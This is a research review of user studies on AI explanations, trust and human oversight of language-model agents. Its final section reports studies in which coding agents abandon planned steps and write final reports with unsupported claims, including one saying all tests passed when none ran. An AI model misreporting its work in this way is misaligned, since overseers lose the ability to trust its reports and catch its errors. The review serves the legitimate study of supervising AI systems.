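*Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree* (Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment that supposedly contradicts Pandeva's result. It used models that classify patients as having a high or low risk of heart disease. In the paper's example, the local explanation is that Mr Bender has a high risk because his weight is unhealthy and he drinks more than 124.5 millilitres of alcohol a day, even though he is not a heavy smoker and his cholesterol is not high. The global explanation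 consists of all four rules that lead to a high-risk result and a note that Mr Bender meets the fourth.

The researchers analysed answers from 49 online participants. Each participant saw five patients, one with a SHAP list and four with explanations based on decision trees. The trees for the "hard" explanations were larger and their rules went against common assumptions about health. All scores run from 0 to 1:

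| Average score | Local, easy | Local, hard | Global, easy | Global, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understood why the system made this prediction | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Understood how it would treat another patient | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Found the explanation too long | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Errors in naming the factors the model uses | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.30 |

The first two rows show no significant difference between local and global explanations (p = 0.42 and p = 0.44). The second row is surprising, because a list of all the rules should be much more useful than a single rule for working out the model's prediction for another patient. People who had read only one patient's rule felt almost as well prepared to do this as people who had read the full list. We don't know if they were, because nobody asked them to predict another patient's risk.

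Global explanations led to significantly more errors, but some of the gap comes from the scoring. The correct answer was every factor in that patient's rule for a local explanation, but every factor in the whole tree for a global one. Suppose someone reads about Mr Bender and ticks only weight and alcohol, out of 11 factors. This answer misses two factors with the local explanation, an error of 0.18, and three with the global one, an error of 0.27. Each column also used a different patient and tree, so the explanations were not the only thing that varied.

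Sivaprasad and colleagues nevertheless state that most participants preferred global explanations. They base this on a computer program that sorted people into three groups by their answers. One group of 16 strongly preferred global explanations, and another of 11 strongly preferred local ones. The largest group, of 22, gave global explanations the highest ratings but rated local ones almost as highly. Such a program will divide people into groups even if their tastes differ only by chance, so the result is weak evidence of a majority preference.

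### The claim that global explanations build more trust

Sivaprasad and colleagues did not measure trust in the heart-disease experiment, although Pandeva cites it as claiming that global explanations build trust better than local ones. They suggest in their introduction that global explanations have greater potential to build trust, and call their study a preliminary step towards testing this. Because the idea was a hypothesis, the firefighting result does not contradict it.

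Aechtner and colleagues used the admissions survey to test whether explanations increase trust, but they checked only whether the average trust rating was above the middle of the scale. They did not compare it with the trust of people who had seen no explanation, so the survey could not show whether trust had risen. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, which has a similar weakness, medical staff rated how far they agreed that explanations had increased their trust, on a five-point scale with zero as neutral. The averages were 0.54 for lists of influential factors, 0.37 for counterfactuals (descriptions of what would have changed the result) and 0.30 for rules. People may agree with such a statement out of politeness, or because they don't remember how much they trusted the model before.

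Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, included the missing comparison group. They recruited 286 people online and assigned them at random to one of eight groups. Participants answered multiple-choice questions that needed common sense, such as whether a herd of North American animals grazing on a plain was cattle, sheep, bobcats or bison. A virtual agent suggested an answer each time. One group saw only the suggestion, and each of the others also saw one type of explanation:

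- a sentence naming the most relevant detail
- a counterfactual
- a decision tree with three true-or-false checks
- the probability of each answer
- the share of experts who chose the answer
- three similar questions with their answers
- a score for the relevance of each detail

After 14 main questions, participants filled in a trust questionnaire. Average scores ranged from 60.5 for the group shown the experts' votes to 66.2 for the group shown similar questions, with no significant differences between any types of explanation or between any type and no explanation. The decision-tree group averaged 61.0, and the group without explanations averaged 63.1. With about 36 people in each of these two groups and a standard deviation of 11 points, the tree's effect on trust could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about 7 points to a gain of about 3. The tree therefore probably did not raise trust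 much and may have lowered it.

The decision tree came closest to a global explanation because it showed a procedure that someone could follow. But each tree applied to only one question, and participants were told that a different agent answered each time, so they had no single system whose overall strategy they could learn. The other six explanations were all local. The experiment therefore supports the claim that explaining individual suggestions does little for trust more strongly than it supports any conclusion about general rules.

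The random assignment showed no effect on trust. Participants who found their explanations clearer did trust the agent more (a correlation of 0.56), and Silva and colleagues take this to confirm that an explainable agent is inherently more trustworthy. But the correlation is weaker evidence than the random assignment, because people who like an agent may rate both it and its explanations highly.

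### A map of everything the model finds difficult

In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025) tested whether people trust the right model. They asked 196 people to imagine running a company and choosing software to recognise handwritten digits. One group of 96 received only accuracy figures. The other 100 also received a visual explanation, consisting of a map of the whole data set and some individual images. Each point on the map was one image, and its colour showed whether the model was certain about it. An image counted as uncertain if the model was unsure of its answer or if someone could easily trick the model by altering the image.

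Both groups first compared two models using only their accuracy on two sets of images. One model had scored 99% on the first set but only 80% on the second, which suggests that it had memorised the first. The other model had scored 95% and 90%. Participants rated it 0.58 points more trustworthy on a six-point scale (p < 0.001), so many of them could recognise the better model from these figures.

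The visual group then compared two more models, which had identical accuracy figures. The worse model was uncertain about many images, including clearly written digits. The better one was uncertain about far fewer, all of them badly written. Participants trusted the better model 0.60 points more (p < 0.001), about half a standard deviation. Since the accuracy figures were the same, the visual explanation must have caused the difference in trust.

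This is the best evidence from prediction models that information about a system's general behaviour can help people place trust where it is warranted. But it does not show that the global information was responsible, because no group saw only the map or only the images. The group with accuracy figures alone also never saw the second pair. Of the 85 people who answered a question about how they had decided, 36 said they had looked at the number of certain or uncertain points on the map, and 29 said they had judged the individual images.

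The people who counted uncertain points may also have been lucky, because an overconfident model would have few uncertain points too, and they would probably have trusted it. People who checked whether the model was uncertain about the right images would have been harder to fool. The experiment could not separate these strategies, because the model with fewer uncertain points also had the more sensible labels.

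Newen and colleagues also compared the two groups' overall opinions. Neither satisfaction (p = 0.25) nor trust (p = 0.93) differed significantly. These null results are more informative than those from the firefighting robot, because the groups were five times as large. A difference of more than about 0.3 points on the five-point satisfaction scale, or 0.4 points on the seven-point trust scale, is unlikely. The visual explanation did slightly worse on a separate set of questions about mistrust. Newen and colleagues call this difference significant, but its p-value of 0.07 is above their threshold of 0.05.

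However, participants rated their trust in the explanation, not the model, using statements such as "This explanation is reliable". They may have found the map confusing and still used it to pick the better model. Some complained about the map's background colours, which showed estimates of how the model would handle images it had not seen.

Another experiment, *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), tested something between a local and a global explanation. An ordinary counterfactual gives one change that would alter a prediction, for example that an apartment would be cheaper at 45 square metres, while an interval counterfactual covers a range, such as every size from 40 to 50. Only the interval version significantly improved people's understanding of the model and the trust they demonstrated in it, compared with no explanation. This fits the idea that people benefit from learning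 how a model treats more than one case, but it does not show that the interval version is better than the ordinary one.

### Following wrong advice

To test for over-reliance, Silva and colleagues had the agent give wrong suggestions on 5 of the 14 main questions. The explanation always supported the suggestion, even a wrong one. The type of explanation had no significant effect on how often people accepted correct advice, accepted wrong advice, or answered questions correctly.

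Participants did say they agreed more with the wrong suggestions when the explanation was a decision tree. They rated their agreement after each suggestion, with scores above zero meaning they agreed. The average was 10.8 with decision trees, compared with −13.7 with relevance scores and −13.5 with one-sentence explanations (p = 0.02 for both differences). A decision tree may make a wrong answer look well reasoned. Each person gave several of the roughly 1,400 ratings, so these p-values are probably too small. Silva and colleagues warn that several kinds of explanation may make people rely more on an agent that is wrong, but their results show only a difference in stated agreement.

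*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a newer experiment, found that explaining individual pieces of advice changed people's behaviour only when the advice was correct. The explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. People followed correct advice 74.6% of the time with explanations and 69.9% without (p = 0.007). They overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.52). A supervisor who changed in the same way would leave more good decisions alone without catching more errors.

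People may do better if they know in advance what a wrong suggestion looks like. *Design and Preliminary Results of a User Study Measuring Diverse Explainability Preferences* (Tambwekar, Silva and Gombolay, 2023) describes a study in which 17 people directed a simulated self-driving car through an unfamiliar city. The car suggested a turn at each junction, and after the first practice task 30% of its suggestions were wrong. The researchers told participants that an irrelevant reason, such as the time of day or the radio station, meant the suggestion was wrong.

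This rule is a small piece of global information. Unlike the firefighting robot's general rules, it concerns when the system fails. Participants still had to find the irrelevant reason in each explanation, which was a sentence, a decision tree of the car's logic or a heat map like those in the Pac-Man experiments. They accepted significantly less wrong advice with sentences than with heat maps (p < 0.01). Tambwekar and colleagues report no significant difference between the tree and the other formats, although participants liked the tree least. Because everyone knew the rule, the experiment shows that the format affects how well people can apply such a rule, but not how much the rule itself helped.

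### From advice to supervising a robot

General rules may help more when people cannot easily check the system's answer for themselves. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) finds mixed results. Global explanations improved understanding, raised trust or prevented excessive trust in some studies, but added work without improving performance in others. The favourable studies involved predictions from data, such as the risk that someone will commit another crime, where users cannot easily see how the facts lead to the result. The unfavourable ones involved text that users could read for themselves.

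This pattern comes from only a few studies, and other factors could explain it. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) describes an earlier comparison of global and local explanations in which the benefit depended largely on how much users knew about the subject. The pattern and the effect of user knowledge could both apply to robots. Someone who can see a robot vacuum heading for a cable doesn't need a rule to recognize the mistake, but someone supervising a robot in a smoke-filled building sees less than its sensors detect and might gain more from knowing its rules.

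Most of the experiments on advice also gave people little experience with any one system. Silva's participants met a supposedly new agent at every question, and Newen's made their judgements without watching any model work. A robot's supervisor sees many decisions by the same system, and this experience may outweigh anything they read beforehand. In *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, Stites, Matzen and colleagues (2026) had people watch a simulated algorithm do a simple visual task with either 90% or 60% accuracy. They told some participants in advance about a bias in its performance. This did not significantly affect trust ratings or the brain responses they measured, and they concluded that trust develops mainly through watching a system perform.

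That conclusion agrees with Pandeva's suggestion that people judged the firefighting robot by what it did. But it may hold only where mistakes are frequent and obvious. Users soon notice the weaknesses of an algorithm that is wrong 10% or 40% of the time. If a robot fails only once a month, in one type of situation, its supervisor has almost nothing to learn from, so a warning beforehand could be much more useful.

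Time pressure is another difference. People reading about Mary or Mr Bender could study the explanation for as long as they liked, and Silva and colleagues found that no type of explanation significantly changed how long participants took. The car in Tambwekar's study stopped at each junction until it received an answer. Van der Waa and colleagues' pandemic simulation did not pause in this way, and the health professionals who took part made little use of their explanations. The null results from advice experiments therefore don't rule out that general rules learned beforehand help when time is short.

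Finally, advice has no effect until someone acts on it. Silva's participants had to choose an answer to every question, even if they ignored the agent. A robot that acts by default carries out its decision unless the supervisor notices and stops it, and it may be halfway through an action when the mistake becomes visible. Supervisors may therefore let more of a robot's errors pass than these experiments suggest.

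## Language-model agents that show their plan

Agents built on language models also act by default. When a user asks one to book a flight, the agent chooses the steps and carries them out with tools such as a web browser or a payment service. Some agents show a plan for the whole task before they start, which is often the closest a user gets to an explanation of the agent's strategy.

A plan covers one task and is not the agent's policy, so experiments with plans are only indirect evidence about global explanations. They are still useful because they test whether people notice mistakes in an agent's planned or completed actions.

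### Everyday tasks with an editable plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 online participants who used an AI agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit-card bill and setting an alarm. The agent, which ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, wrote a plan in numbered steps, then turned each main step into a single action, such as a payment.

About half of the participants could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps. Independently of this, about half could step in while the agent worked, by approving each action, giving written feedback or specifying a different action. This produced four groups of 60 to 64 people. Everyone saw the plan and said whether they trusted it to produce a correct outcome, so the experiment tests whether involvement helps, not whether seeing a plan is better than seeing none.

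| Share of tasks completed correctly | Agent worked alone | Participant could step in |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | 54% | 53% |
| Editable plan | 47% | 56% |

Neither letting people edit the agent's plans nor letting them step in to change its actions significantly affected overall success or scores on a trust questionnaire, though most people used these options. Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, and of the 124 who could step in, 114 changed at least one action.

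The effects varied by task, which the averages hide. Editing sometimes fixed a flawed plan for a currency exchange, but it also damaged a correct plan for setting alarms. Success on the alarm task was 95% and 89% in the two groups with a fixed plan, compared with 75% and 82% in the two that could edit it. Stepping in helped most with planning a trip to Japan, where the agent tended to pick an itinerary that did not match the request. Among users with a fixed plan for that task, success rose from 6% to 23% when they could step in.

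People who could edit the plans also reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and less confidence in the plans. Their lower confidence was not directed at the flawed plans, where it would have been useful.

### Plausible plans that were wrong

Three of the six plans were flawed. The 63 participants who could neither edit nor step in give the clearest view of how people judged them:

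| Task | Flaw in the plan | Participants who trusted the plan | Tasks completed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Two transactions in one main step | 89% | 0% |
| Credit-card payment | No step to look up the full card number | 79% | 78% |
| Television repair | An unnecessary last step | 90% | 44% |
| Alarm | None | 94% | 95% |
| Flights | None | 87% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | None | 81% | 6% |

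Trust in the plans stayed between 79% and 94%, while their success rates ranged from 0% to 98%. Participants trusted the currency plan, which always failed, slightly more than the flight plan, which almost always worked.

He and colleagues scored trust as calibrated when a participant trusted a good plan or distrusted a flawed one. All four groups averaged about 50%, the same score someone would get by trusting all six original plans. The 127 people with fixed plans could not tell the flawed plans from the good ones, since their distrust averaged about 13% for both.

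A weakness of this score is that it depended on the quality of the plan, although the question was about the outcome. People who trusted the credit-card plan counted as wrong even though the agent usually succeeded, and people who trusted the trip plan counted as right even though the agent usually failed. The currency task shows that judging trust by the outcome would not improve participants' scores much.

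The currency plan also shows why a plan can be hard to judge without knowing the agent's policy. The user wanted to buy euros and then sell dollars, and the plan listed both transactions in a sensible order. But the agent performed only one action per main step, and both transactions were in the same main step, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. To notice the problem, a participant had to apply this rule to the plan.

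The tutorial covered the rule, and participants who could edit the plan only needed to split the step, but just 10% to 13% of them ended up with both transactions completed. To make the edit, they had to remember the rule at the right moment.

A sound plan did not guarantee a correct result either, so even someone who judged every plan perfectly would not have foreseen some of the agent's failures. When the final plan had the highest quality rating, the agent still got 235 of 717 cases wrong (33%), mostly by entering incorrect details or failing to produce a valid action.

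GPT-3.5 Turbo is several generations old, so these success rates are weak evidence about current agents. One participant left most plans alone because "they looked fine", and people's readiness to believe a well-organised plan may have changed less than the models have.

### Checking a finished task

Three newer studies, reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), tested how well people find mistakes after an agent has finished. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. They used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and displays a trace, which consists of its plan, a description of each action and screenshots.

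In the first study, participants could edit the plan and take over the browser while three tasks ran at once. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six attempts, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket, so it estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none of them worked out the right answer.

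The researchers then tried three shorter ways to present the agent's work. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A written summary linked its statements to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made, for example that the family would bring no guests. Participants judged whether each finished answer was correct.

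| Presentation | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Written summary | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

The flowchart most resembles a plan, and people who used it caught the fewest errors. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process seemed reasonable. A list of steps can look reasonable even if the agent misread a price in one of them, whereas a requirement shows people what the answer must get right.

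The comparison is only suggestive. Each presentation came with different tasks, so the flowchart tasks may have been harder, and the best and worst results differ by only six answers. For some tasks, the researchers also accepted "insufficient information" as a correct judgement.

In the last study, an agent running on the newer model GPT-5 produced the answers. Each participant judged four answers with the ordinary trace and four with a new interface that linked a specification to the trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

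| Result | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when catching an error (1–7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Average confidence when missing an error (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report that overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, which they do not consider a meaningful improvement. The counts in the table, inferred from their published averages, show that the whole gain came from judging right answers more accurately. People caught no more errors with the new interface, and when using it they were more confident about the errors they missed than about the ones they caught.

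With 12 participants, these differences are uncertain. The confidence interval for the time participants took when they caught an error runs from 1.54 standard deviations faster to 0.12 slower. The interval for participants' confidence when they missed an error runs from 0.01 to 1.88 standard deviations higher, so it barely excludes zero.

The checklist's green tick marks are one likely cause of the false confidence. The checklist made the agent's account easier to read, but the researchers prepared it from the agent's own trace, so it showed a tick if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement.

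Programmers have a similar problem with code that appears to work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent that sometimes made mistakes. They readily noticed defects that caused a visible failure, but often missed those that passed the available checks, and were often highly confident when they missed them.

### Wanting a preview and reading it

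Participants in these studies had to judge the agent's work, but users outside a laboratory can choose not to read its plan. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 42.1% of the software practitioners surveyed said they sometimes reduce or skip their review of an agent's reasoning because of limited time, fatigue or too much information.

Yet people dislike it when an agent acts without a preview. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students use a general-purpose agent for five tasks. When the agent emailed a professor, the students' average trust was 3.10 out of 5, and their wish to approve its actions beforehand was 4.65. Students regretted delegating when the agent acted without a preview, even if they considered the result successful. A plan may therefore be valuable because it lets people refuse an action they never wanted, such as sending the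 email at all. To do that, they need to know what they want, which is easier than finding a hidden mistake. The study did not compare agents with and without plans, so it cannot show how much a preview would have helped.

Displaying the plan during the task can also distract users. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of manipulative website designs, users had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its live actions. They focused on interpreting the agent and were more likely to miss tricks on the website. The formula in the apartment-pricing experiments may have distracted people in a similar way.

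### Which explanations led people to accept wrong answers

Besides plans, many language models show the reasoning behind an answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether such explanations help people who cannot check the answer themselves. These explanations are local, but they are relevant to plans because both can make an answer look well reasoned.

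The participants were high-school graduates in five groups of 25. Each person judged a model's answers to eight difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong, and each correct judgement earned 25 cents. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other four groups also saw one of the following for every answer, with a different type for each group: the model's full reasoning trace, a summary of that trace, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments both for and against it.

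| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 points |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 points |

The last column shows how well people told right answers from wrong ones. Someone who accepted every answer would score zero. The one-sided argument was the only explanation that increased acceptance of wrong answers, by about 4 points. Arguments for and against reduced acceptance of wrong answers by about 7 points.

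In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the full reasoning trace accepted more right answers and almost exactly the same share of wrong ones, so they distinguished between the two as well as people who saw two-sided arguments did. These figures do not support the contrast the paper draws, that traces make people accept answers whether or not they are correct, while only two-sided arguments really help people tell the difference. The two-sided group did catch more errors (53% against 46%), which matters more to a supervisor if a missed error could do serious harm.

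The paper's own measure of false trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. This share was 47.3% in the group without explanations and between 40.9% and 43.9% in the others. The results section has no significance tests. With about 100 judgements of wrong answers per group, the margin of error for a difference between two groups is roughly 14 percentage points, so none of the differences in how often groups accepted wrong answers is reliable.

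Participants' ratings of helpfulness were a poor guide to whether an explanation helped them judge answers correctly. When they called a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they called it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly, possibly because an unconvincing explanation made them more suspicious of the answer.

### When the account does not match the behaviour

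The firefighting robot followed a formula, so a researcher could check every sentence about its rules. A language model produces its plan as text, and that text may not describe what will determine its later actions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) warns that agents can give misleading accounts of their own behaviour, and cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

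Readers may be unable to tell a true account of an AI's reasoning from an invented one. In the exam experiment, a different model wrote the one-sided arguments without seeing how the original model had reasoned. Participants still said that 83% of these arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% of the original model's reasoning traces. Even those traces may not reflect the computation that produced the answer.

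Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measured how closely coding agents follow their plans. They analysed 5,851 recorded sessions in which developers used agents in their own projects. In the 2,646 sessions with both a recoverable plan and a log of actions, agents abandoned an average of 28% of the planned steps. The true figure may be somewhat lower, because the program that extracted the plans sometimes added steps that were not in the agent's text (33 of the 171 steps checked by hand).

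An agent may have a good reason to abandon its plan, such as discovering that a file it intended to edit is already correct. Sessions with larger departures from the plan were no more likely to end with a developer changing the agent's code (odds ratio 1.00, confidence interval 0.74 to 1.35). A supervisor who stepped in at every departure would therefore interrupt a lot of good work.

The agents' final reports were also incomplete, mentioning on average about one action in eleven. This low share partly reflects the counting method, since each claim could match at most one action, and the median report made only four claims while the median session had 59 actions. A bigger problem is that some reports made unsupported claims. One stated that all tests had passed, although the log showed no tests being run.

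Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the more an agent's actions departed from its plan, the more closely its report resembled the plan. A developer who sees that the two match might conclude that the agent did what it had intended, but the match is weak evidence because the agent wrote both. The researchers compared only broad types of action, such as reading or editing a file, and do not conclude that the reports were wrong about results.

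Researchers could test how much this matters for supervision by giving some users a plan that the agent follows and others a plan that it does not, then comparing how many errors each group catches. The experiments by He, Grunde-McLaughlin, Palod and their colleagues did not make this comparison. Palod and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues that varied whether explanations of a model's responses were faithful. When people saw the responses one at a time, they trusted those with unfaithful explanations as much as those with faithful ones. That study measured stated trust in individual responses, not supervision of an agent.

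Software could check an agent's explanation before a user reads it. The method in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) splits an explanation of a game-playing policy into separate claims and tests each one against the policy. The method has not yet been tested with people, and the paper calls for a study of whether the checked explanations help them predict the policy better.

In the currency task, the plan included a sale of dollars that the agent never made. A trial run would have exposed the missing sale, but 89% of the people who could only read the plan trusted it.
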